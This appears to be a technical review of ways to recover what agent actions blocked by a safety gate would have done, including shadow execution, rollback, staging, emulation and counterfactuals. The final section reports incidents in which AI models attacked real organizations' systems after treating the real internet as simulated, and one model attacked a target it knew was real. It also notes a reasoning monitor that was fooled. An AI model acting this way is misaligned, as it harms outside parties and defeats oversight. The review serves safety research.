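*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* describes GIRA, an agent for handling outages. Its gate can block a call, escalate it, or rewrite it, for example into a dry run. As with other substitutions, the harness should tell the agent about the change. Otherwise, the agent may see a dry run's list of files to delete and conclude that it deleted them.

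In 2,250 simulated runs across nine configurations, instructions planted by attackers succeeded 64% of the time with no gate and never with GIRA's full gate. Fixing the incident took 4.7 steps with the full gate and 2.4 without one. These figures describe the whole gate, so they don't show what the dry runs contributed. The test also used a mock planner instead of a language model, so it can't show how a model would respond to a preview.

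### Shadow execution

In shadow execution, the harness runs the blocked action in an isolated copy of the environment and records the result:

1. When the agent proposes the action, the harness takes a snapshot of the environment.
2. It creates a separate copy, called a fork or branch, from the snapshot.
3. It runs the action in the fork and records the output and every change.
4. It runs anything else that would reveal the consequences.
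5. It discards the fork.

For `cache_old`, step 4 matters most, because the evaluator has to start the nightly job in the fork to see any harm. Running the job in a second fork that still has the directory also helps. If the job fails only in the fork without `cache_old`, the deletion is the likely cause.

Copying a whole server for every blocked action would be slow, so most systems use copy-on-write. The fork shares the original's data and copies a piece only when something changes it.

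Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, describe BranchFS, a file system that works this way. A new branch starts as an empty layer on top of the original files. When a command reads a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's layer first and then in the original directory. When a command first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the layer and changes the copy. When a command deletes a file, BranchFS adds a marker, called a tombstone, that hides the original from that branch.

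After `rm -rf cache_old`, the branch would contain tombstones marking the files as deleted, but all the data would still be on disk. An evaluator who checks free space in the branch may see no change and would have to add up the sizes of the deleted files instead.

A harness ends a branch either by committing it, which applies its deletions and changed files to the original directory, or by aborting it, which discards them. Shadow execution always ends in an abort. In Wang and Zheng's tests, creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the original directory held 100 files or 10,000. Aborting took 0.3 milliseconds after a 1 KB change and 0.9 milliseconds after a 1 MB change.

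BranchFS makes the original read-only while branches exist. This prevents conflicts but would disrupt a live server. A script could also change a real file by writing through a link in the branch that points to an absolute path outside it.

BranchFS also doesn't copy running programs. Wang and Zheng propose a Linux system call, `branch()`, that would cover processes and memory as well, but they have not yet built it.

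### Forking a running program

Suppose a database on the server has files open in `cache_old`. On Linux, a program can keep using a deleted file it already had open, so the database might work until its next restart and then fail. An evaluator with only a copy of the files can't reproduce this, because they would have to start the database afresh.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forks a whole running container, an isolated environment that holds programs together with their files. The fork includes the container's processes, memory and internal network connections. During the fork, the software marks every page of memory as shared and read-only. When a program in either copy tries to write to a page, the processor raises a fault, and the software makes a private copy of that 4 KB page before the write goes ahead.

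The researchers tested this on a chip-design program that takes a long time to load. Forking a session took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds to save the session and load it again. For a larger design, the times were 3.01 and 185.7 seconds.

Sharing also saves memory, but the saving shrinks as the copies diverge. Six copies of the smaller session used 7.5 GB right after the fork, compared with 25.1 GB for six separately loaded sessions. After each copy had done some work, the figures were 12.2 and 27.9 GB. The copies would probably stay similar if an evaluator only wanted to run one blocked command and a follow-up check.

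### Running an action and undoing it

A fork of the agent's machine does not include the remote services the agent uses. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles some of these by recording how to undo each remote change.

To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for current calls to finish, freezes the agent's sandbox, and saves its files, its process memory, and its position in a log of remote calls. All remote calls go through a proxy, which rewrites each one into a form that Planarian can reverse and rejects any that it can't make reversible. For a database update, the proxy saves the original rows, makes the change, and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. The prototype has rewriting rules for SQL databases, and other services would need their own.

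A rollback reverses the remote changes, starting with the latest, and then restores the local files and processes. On recorded system administration and database tasks, Planarian added 1% to 3% to completion time. Saving a full snapshot each time added 20% on one set of tasks and 59% on another. Planarian's overhead is low partly because it takes snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next response, so a faster model would leave less time to take them without delaying the agent.

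An evaluator could use rollback to run a blocked action for real, record the result and undo it. But the effects are real until the rollback, so if the deletion ran on the live server, the nightly job might start before Planarian restored `cache_old`. Planarian's guarantee for remote services also assumes that no other user affects the data that the agent reads and changes.

Forking is safer but works with fewer services. If a remote service can only undo changes, Planarian stops a forked sandbox from using it, because the fork's changes would reach the original branch too. A fork can include a remote database only if the database can create branches of its own, as Neon and Dolt can.

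### Matching the action and the starting state

A shadow result is good evidence about a blocked action only if the fork ran the same action from the same state. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that speeds up agents by predicting their tool calls and starting to run them in forks before the agent makes them. The system enforces this condition by using a fork's result only if the agent then makes exactly that call and the fork started from the current version of the files.

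The same rule would suit an evaluator. Suppose the user approves the deletion an hour after the block, and a program has written to `cache_old` in the meantime. The earlier shadow result is still evidence about the blocked proposal, but it may not hold for the new one. AOSpec's version check covers only the file system, so it would miss a change in the time of day or in a remote service.

Matched branches extend this from single actions to whole conversations. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for agents on long tasks, defines branches that start from a recorded conversation and a saved environment. Each branch keeps everything before a chosen turn the same and changes only the response at that turn. In one example, a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to a consultant and says that management has approved it, but the system has no record of approval.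 The agent tries to share the file in the original run, but in the branch it first requests valid authorization.

With such branches, an evaluator could run the deletion of `cache_old` in one branch and block the same deletion in another. Yi and Song's definition doesn't require this stricter comparison. In a third branch, the agent could ask the user.

BLINDSPOT labels each branch by the evidence behind it. An "executed" branch ran in the environment from the saved state. For a "validated" branch, fixed checks of the policy or state were enough to establish the effect. For an "estimated" branch, the outcome was inferred without a full run. The benchmark reports the three separately, and evaluators who recover blocked outcomes should do the same to avoid counting estimates as results.

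### Emulation

In emulation, a language model writes the result that a tool would probably return, and the tool itself never runs. The harness gives the model a description of the tool, the history so far and the proposed call. ToolEmu made the approach well known in 2023 by using GPT-4 to emulate tools in safety tests.

In newer work, researchers often train "world models" to predict how an environment will respond. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that recent world models for language-model agents mostly predict what an action would lead to, and leave the agent to work out the current state. With `cache_old`, the current state is the hard part. Any capable model can predict that `rm -rf` will remove a directory, but not whether a job on this server reads from it. It could generate an equally convincing error log or success message for the nightly job, and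 neither would be evidence about the server.

AOSpec gives some idea of how often a small model can predict a tool's output. On one set of command-line runs, a 0.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on records of tool use matched the real output exactly on its first guess 29.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% without fine-tuning. With five guesses, the rates were 32.9% with fine-tuning and 28.1% without.

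Exact match is a harsh standard, since a different process number counts as a miss, and a larger model would probably score higher. But Chen, Guo and colleagues point out that some results depend on files, processes or resources that don't appear in the agent's context, and a larger model wouldn't have access to those either.

Emulation is still useful for testing what an agent would attempt, because it can cover any tool without risking real damage. But it is much weaker evidence of what a particular blocked action would have done.

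### Staged execution

In staged execution, the harness accepts an action but holds its effects until a check or a person approves them. *Cordon* does this for a whole task in three phases:

1. Prepare. File changes and deletions go into a shadow copy. Emails, network requests and other external actions go into an outbox.
2. Validate. Cordon checks all the pending effects together, along with a record of the earlier results that each one depends on.
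3. Commit or abort. Cordon either applies the file changes and releases the outbox, or discards both.

After `rm -rf cache_old`, the agent would see that the directory was gone and could continue with its task, while the real directory stayed in place until the commit. In a similar Cordon test, a cleanup command stayed within the folder where the agent had permission to work but would have deleted many files. Cordon counted the staged deletions and discarded them because they exceeded a limit.

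The count shows how many files a command would delete, which may not be clear from the command's text. It doesn't show whether anyone needs those files, so Cordon would also stop the deletion of a junk directory that contains too many files.

Checking effects together can reveal harm that a gate would miss by checking one call at a time. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log, and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Even if the message no longer contains the exact key, Cordon's record shows that the message came from a log with a secret in it.

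Cordon stopped the risky effect before commit in all 45 test workflows, while strategies based on existing defenses stopped it in 14. The comparison somewhat favors Cordon because the researchers built the workflows around risks that show up across a whole transaction. Discarding staged changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. When an approver allowed every action, the average task took 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.55.

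To save time, Cordon's snapshots leave out folders such as `.git` and `node_modules`, so the shadow copy may not show what a command would do there. Cordon also can't undo an external action after releasing it. If the approver rejects an action in the outbox, its outcome stays missing, as it would after an ordinary block.

### An email and a bank transfer

Suppose a gate blocks an agent's email telling a customer that their account will close. A dry run could show the final text, the attachments and the recipient, which might be enough to catch a wrong address. In shadow execution, the agent could send the message to a fake mail server, and the evaluator could confirm that it would have gone out. With staging, the real message would wait in an outbox.

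None of these shows whether the customer would have ignored the email, complained or moved their money elsewhere. An emulator can write a reply, but it would only be a guess at what that customer would have said.

If the bank offers a preview, it could show the fee for a blocked $2,000 transfer and check the balance and account number. Shadow execution would need a test version of the bank's system, which might accept a transfer that the real bank's fraud checks would stop. Running the transfer and then undoing it is a poor option because the recipient may not send the money back, and even a successful return leaves two transactions on the record. Staging prevents the harm until someone approves the transfer, but the agent gets no confirmation number, so any step that needs one has to wait.

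### Where isolation fails

The email and the transfer both depend on something outside the copy. If the copy stays connected to the bank, a shadow transfer moves real money. If the harness cuts the connection, the transfer fails for a reason that would not have applied to the blocked action, and an evaluator who missed this would record a network error as the action's outcome.

Passwords and keys create a similar choice, because a command in the fork can act on real accounts if the credentials are real and may fail at the login if they are fake. If a blocked command would upload a private key, running it in a fork with open internet access causes the harm that the gate prevented, and discarding the fork doesn't undo the leak. Cordon's sandbox blocks network access by default and sends any permitted traffic through a proxy with a list of allowed hosts.

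Time is hard to isolate. The job that reads `cache_old` runs at night, so the evaluator has to wait, start it early or change the fork's clock, and the job might behave differently as a result. Taking a snapshot can also affect timing, including the timing of a game's frames. When Guo, Chen and colleagues tested Planarian on video games, they checked for this effect by taking snapshots without letting the agent roll back. An agent still scored higher than it did without snapshots.

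AOSpec doesn't run a call in advance if it can't isolate the call's effects. This rule is even more important for shadow execution, because a gate has already flagged the action as risky. An evaluator who followed it would run the deletion in a fork but report the real effects of the email and the transfer as unknown.

### Fresh runs and strict counterfactuals

Even a perfectly isolated run may not show what would have happened at the moment of the block. Let the outcome be

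$$Z = f(A, U)$$

where $A$ is the action and $U$ is everything else that affects the result, including chance. A fresh run of the blocked action draws a new $U$, and its result is called an interventional outcome. A strict counterfactual keeps the $U$ of the original occasion.

Suppose the nightly job usually downloads its data and reads `cache_old` only when a remote server is down, which happens one night in ten. If the evaluator deletes `cache_old` and runs the job under the conditions of a random night, the job has a 10% chance of failing.

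Now suppose the log shows that the job ran slowly on the night of the block. It runs slowly on 80% of nights when the server is down and 10% of nights when it is up. A strict counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Abduction uses the log to infer the hidden conditions. The probability that the server was down is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 0.47$$

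2. Action changes one thing, so that the deletion runs.
3. Prediction works out the result under the inferred conditions. The job fails with probability 0.47.

Averaged over all nights, both methods give 10%, so fresh runs are enough to estimate a rate of harm. But an evaluator who wants to know whether this particular block prevented a failure should use 47%.

Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, apply the three steps to an agent that configures a mobile network. The agent turns a user's instruction into a configuration, the network returns measurements, and the agent writes a report. They ask what the report would have been if the user had asked for something else. The method is the same as for unblocking an action, except that they change the user's instruction.

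Both the agent and the network involve chance. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities. One way to do this is to add a random number to the log of each candidate's probability and pick the highest total:

$$A_i = \arg\max_v \{\log P_{i,v} + U_{i,v}\}$$

Here $P_{i,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and $U_{i,v}$ is the random number. If the system saves the random numbers, it can reuse them with a different instruction. The network's hidden conditions, such as signal quality, are not recorded, so a neural network estimates them from the configuration and the measurements.

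Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted network speed was 0.15 with this method, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the full system and 0.33 for a fresh run in a simplified simulator. Keeping the original conditions therefore mattered more than using the real system. However, the "real" network was also a simulation, built with the same software as the simplified one. A simulator of a company's servers and customers would probably be much less accurate.

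Farzaneh and colleagues also generate several candidate reports and calibrate when to stop so that, with a chosen probability, the set contains a good match. The calibration needs cases where the true counterfactual is known. They could get these by rerunning their simulation with the same random seed, but an evaluator can't do this for a deletion blocked on a live server.

Shadow execution falls between a fresh run and a strict counterfactual. Forking the live container when the agent proposes the action keeps its files, memory and program state, so it preserves much of $U$, but not network traffic, the clock or what other people do.

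### Comparing the methods

| Method | Fidelity | Cost | Safety | Effects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Good for the tool's direct effects | Very low | High if the preview only reads | Whatever the tool can preview |
| Shadow execution, files only | High for files | About 0.3 ms to create a branch in BranchFS | High if the fork has no outside access | Files |
| Shadow execution, live fork | High for files and running programs | 1 to 3 s per fork in TimeTravelContainer | High if the fork has no outside access | Files, memory and processes in the container |
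| Running and undoing | A real result, if nothing else changes meanwhile | 1% to 3% more time in Planarian | Lower, because effects are real until the rollback | Local state and reversible remote changes |
| Staged execution | High for local changes, none for actions still in the outbox | 23% more time in Cordon when every action is approved | High until release | Local files, with external actions on hold |
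| Emulation | Low where the result depends on hidden facts | One or more model calls | High, because no tool runs | Any effect, but only as a guess |
| Counterfactual simulation | As good as the simulator and the inferred conditions | High, because someone has to build the simulator | High | Whatever the simulator includes |

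## Whether recovered outcomes help

An evaluator can count a recovered outcome, but whether the outcome helps the agent is less clear. In principle it should, because the agent can learn about `cache_old` itself from a result, whereas a denial is mostly evidence about the gate. But the agent still has to read the result correctly and act on it, and several experiments suggest that agents often fail to.

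### Belief-Invariant World-Modeling

Yi and Song propose Belief-Invariant World-Modeling (BIWM) as a remedy for the differences they measured between harnesses. It requires no training and has two stages. The first, evidence exposure, restores information that a harness hid or compressed. Its five components include shadow execution, which adds a sandbox result to the record without replacing what really happened, and a log of blocked actions.

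The second stage, alignment, combines the model's reports for the same task and step under different harnesses. It takes the most common answer for categories, such as the type of failure, and the average for numbers. It also records how much the reports differed, as a measure of uncertainty.

Yi and Song added each component to one harness and measured again how far its belief reports diverged from those under the raw harness:

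| Component | Added to | Change, coding tasks | Cases that rose | Change, Terminal-Bench | Cases that rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common format for records | Structured | +0.011 | 15 of 24 | +0.005 | 4 of 10 |
| Blocked-action log | Risk-gated | +0.019 | 13 of 24 | +0.034 | 6 of 10 |
| Full history of repairs | Repair-heavy | +0.131 | 22 of 24 | +0.007 | 5 of 10 |
| Marks for unchecked states | Verification-selective | +0.030 | 18 of 24 | +0.025 | 8 of 10 |
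| Shadow execution | Cost-aware | +0.019 | 10 of 24 | −0.002 | 4 of 10 |

Shadow execution had little visible effect. On the coding tasks, the average score rose although fewer than half of the cases improved, so a few large increases must account for the rise. Without any added component, the cost-aware harness's scores differed by 0.033 between two runs of the study at the same horizon (0.414 and 0.381), so a change of 0.019 could easily be noise.

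The choice of harness is a bigger problem. The cost-aware harness skips expensive checks, so its missing evidence is more likely to come from a skipped test than from a blocked deletion. Yi and Song added shadow execution to the risk-gated harness, but only together with four other components. The five components together raised divergence by 0.128 on the coding tasks and 0.067 on Terminal-Bench. It is unknown how much of the increase came from learning what blocked actions would have done.

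Alignment reduced growth divergence (the part of divergence that covers state, failure type and forecasts) for all five harnesses. The risk-gated harness had the largest reduction, 0.036, from 0.487 to 0.451. That starting value is hard to reconcile with the 0.154 given elsewhere in the paper for the same harness and horizon. The paper also reports the effect of full evidence exposure on this harness as 0.005 in one table and 0.190 in another.

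### Why divergence cannot settle the question

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 that deleting `cache_old` is harmless, under both the raw and the gated harness. In a shadow run, the nightly job then fails without the directory, and the gated agent's estimate drops to 0.02. Divergence rises because the gated agent now has good evidence that the raw agent lacks. If the raw agent's estimate had already been 0.02, the same evidence would have made the two agree. A misleading shadow result, such as a job that failed only because the fork had no network, would change divergence in the same way as an accurate one.

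Alignment is almost guaranteed to reduce divergence, because averaging pulls numbers together, but it can also replace a correct belief with a wrong one. For example, say five harnesses let the deletion through, and under each the model reports that the directory is gone, with a 0.9 chance that this is harmless. Under the gated harness, it correctly reports that the directory is still there and puts the chance at 0.44. The majority answer is then that the directory is gone, which is false for the gated agent, and the average chance is 0.82. A careful reader would take the recorded disagreement as a warning, but the combined answer is still worse than the gated answer it replaced.

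With all the components added, the model's early forecasts matched its own later beliefs better under the three harnesses Yi and Song list. They describe this as a change in internal consistency, with no evidence of better accuracy. BIWM is a reasonable way to find where harnesses hide evidence, but it doesn't show whether that evidence helps.

### Warnings about calls that cannot work

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of help. Coding agents often make calls that refer to something that doesn't exist, such as a missing file or a misnamed Python function. StateMirror works out what each proposed call depends on and checks the real environment for it without running the call. If something is missing, the agent gets a warning that names it.

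Agents given such warnings for 100 faulty calls, without the error output, repaired 95 of them. In live runs, the first replacement call worked in 45 of 46 cases. Shan and colleagues then compared 79 tasks with and without intervention. Blocking the faulty call and warning the agent cut its working time by 15.8% and its token use by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way.

It makes sense that the agent did not solve more tasks with StateMirror. Without it, the faulty call would have run and returned an error, so the agent would have learned the same thing slightly later. After a safety block, the agent never sees the outcome, so recovering it could help more than it did here.

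A recovered outcome could also be harder to use than a warning about a missing file. Such a warning describes the present state and usually points to the correction. Heeding it doesn't conflict with the agent's goal, because the call could never have done what the agent wanted. A shadow run of the blocked deletion, however, might show 22 GB freed and a crashed nightly job. The agent then has to weigh the result it wanted against the harm, and the 95% repair rate is little evidence of how well agents do that.

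### Tests of previews

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents accurate previews of their actions in a puzzle game, a navigation task and a robot-arm task. An agent could try an action in a copy of the environment and see the result before taking it. With previews available, six of nine models did worse on average, one did the same, and two did better by 1 or 2 percentage points. Instructing agents to preview their actions lowered success further.

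The previews were correct, so the problem was how agents used them. GPT-5 requested a preview in only 21% of tasks. Llama 4 Maverick requested them in nearly all tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Some agents kept replanning without making progress. Others previewed only the action they already favored and took the result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest previewing several candidates and comparing them. Current agents may well do better, since the tested models are now old and the two that improved, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, were the newest.

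*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test that concerns safety. A language model predicted the effects of an agent's proposed actions. In one condition, the agent could ask for a prediction. In another, a gate checked the prediction and returned risky actions to the agent with feedback. A further version ran the action in a sandbox and based the feedback on what happened, which is close to showing an agent the shadow result of a blocked action. The scores below, out of 100, are for Qwen3.5-27B on digital office tasks.

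| Condition | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Prediction on request | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Gate with predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Gate with sandbox results | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Gate with irrelevant feedback | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Gate with inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

Safety was about 8 points higher with sandbox results than with no prediction. But ordinary predictions gave the same gain, and irrelevant text gave a larger one, so much of the gain probably comes from the gate interrupting the agent, regardless of what the agent learns from the feedback. The inverted predictions are an extreme case, since the agent finished almost nothing and therefore broke few rules.

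The evidence that the content of the outcome matters is stronger for task completion. Agents completed more tasks with sandbox results than with irrelevant text, perhaps because true information helped them find another way. But they completed even more with ordinary predictions. These results come from one model on one benchmark, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

*SafePred* (2026), a guardrail built on similar predictions, reports better results, with over 97.6% safety performance and up to 21.4% better task utility than guardrails that react only to the current observation. But it also gives the agent guidance and replans whole tasks. Zhao and colleagues point out that work of this kind has mostly measured end results, which can't show whether the predictions made the difference.

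The best evidence for restoring hidden information comes from *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 pairs of tasks in which the same request is prohibited in one version and permitted in the other. In one pair, a user asks an agent to delete a retired production database. In the prohibited version, the latest backup failed and the last good one is 13 days old, past a six-day limit. In the permitted version, the latest backup succeeded three days ago. The benchmark hides some of these facts from the agent's ordinary tools, and in one condition adds an audit tool that returns them on request.

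All ten models took prohibited actions in fewer tasks when they had the audit tool. For GPT-6-Luna, the share of tasks fell from 21.0% to 3.0%, the same as when nothing was hidden. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it barely changed, from 88.3% to 87.7%, because that model often acted before querying the audit tool. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since the researchers searched for combinations of hidden facts that caused a failure and then retested them with the audit tool.

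Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter measure that required the agent to ask for the facts, hold back in the prohibited version and finish the permitted one. The best model met it 58.4% of the time and GPT-6-Luna 30.5%. These facts also came from an authoritative source and settled whether the action was allowed, which a shadow result seldom does.

True information also helps when it is unclear whether a call took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that checks the real state of a system before authorizing a retry. The wrapper significantly reduced duplicate side effects in every setting tested. Because the wrapper controlled the retry, this gain depended less on how well the agent interpreted the evidence.

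None of these studies compares a bare denial with the same denial plus a true shadow result, so the case for showing agents what their blocked actions would have done still rests on analogy. An experimenter could test this by running three branches from one saved step: the denial alone, the denial with the shadow result, and the denial with irrelevant text of the same length. The experimenter would then check the agent's stated beliefs in each branch against the known outcome.

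### Who should receive the outcome

An evaluator who wants to know how an agent behaves after a denial should not show the agent the recovered outcome. Seeing it may change what the agent does next, so the test would no longer measure how the agent behaves in a product that returns only denials.

There is also a security reason to withhold a recovered outcome from the agent. If the gate blocks a command that would print a file of passwords, an evaluator can run the command safely in a fork with no outside access. But if the harness then passes the output to the agent, the agent has the passwords, just as if the gate had allowed the call.

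Showing the agent the recovered outcome makes more sense when previews are part of the product and the agent can use them. If the nightly job fails in the shadow run, the agent can leave `cache_old` alone and compress old logs instead. The message should state that nothing changed on the real server and that the agent still lacks permission for the deletion. It should also list the effects the shadow run covered.

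If a block looks mistaken, the person who can lift it needs the result more than the agent does. *ChainClaw* (2026), a framework for agents that make blockchain transactions, gives results to both. It simulates each transaction first, because completed transactions can't be reversed, and reports unsafe outcomes to the agent so that it can replan. If a transaction passes, the user sees a plain-language preview of its effect and cost before signing. A preview might improve on the bare permission prompts that Anthropic's testers readily approved, but it might also make approval feel safer than it is.

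### An invented result can plant a false belief

An emulated success message is only a guess, but an agent may take it as evidence that the blocked deletion is safe. Zhao and colleagues tested how well seven models predicted risks in recorded runs. The models often had fairly high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions, and several got much worse at spotting risks more than one action ahead.

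Labeling the result as a prediction may not be enough, since the agents in Dip and colleagues' experiments often reported a count despite a warning about it. It seems better for the harness to show the agent only results from actions that ran in a matching copy and to report everything else as unknown.

### A harmless-looking preview can invite a harmful act

Even a true result can mislead an agent that reads too much into it. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which the agent received a forecast of zero risk and carried out its action without checking further.

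Suppose that after a block, the agent puts the chance that deleting `cache_old` is harmless at 0.44. The deletion is harmful only if the job needs the directory when a remote server is down, which happens one night in ten. The evaluator deletes the directory in a fork and runs the job there once, under the conditions of a random night, and the job succeeds. It would succeed every time if the deletion is harmless and 90% of the time if it isn't, so the agent's estimate should rise only to 0.47. Raising it above 0.9 would take 24 independent successes. An agent that treats "job completed" as proof that the deletion is harmless is therefore making a large error, even though the preview was accurate.

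A better test would be to run the job with the remote server switched off, because a single run would show whether the job depends on it. But someone has to suspect the dependency to try this. The preview alone should therefore never lift the block. The gate or a person should decide, taking into account the conditions that the preview didn't test.

### An agent may take real effects for simulated ones

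An agent that sees many simulated results might come to treat real ones as simulated too. No study here tests this directly, but a series of incidents at Anthropic is partly analogous. In cybersecurity tests, Claude models worked from prompts describing a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake left them connected to the real internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

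Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on July 30, 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, in which the models seemed to believe that the targets were part of the exercise. That account would strongly support the objection.

Anthropic's fuller assessment in September, which added a fourth incident, supports it less. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence against this, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers edited the record of Claude Mythos 5's run to make the environment look more real, the model's behavior changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the exercise covered it.

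Mistaking real effects for simulated ones was therefore at most part of the cause. The models had also received a false description of their whole environment, which is different from a labeled preview during a real task. Still, the idea of a simulation gave them a convenient reason to discount warning signs, and a harness that mixes simulated and real results could do the same. Anthropic also acknowledges that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to what a model says it believes after a preview.

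Evaluators can avoid relying on the agent to tell simulated calls from real ones by having the harness isolate forks and keep the gate on for every real call. Anthropic found that the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Reviewers should therefore take the label "simulated" from the harness's log, never from the agent's account.
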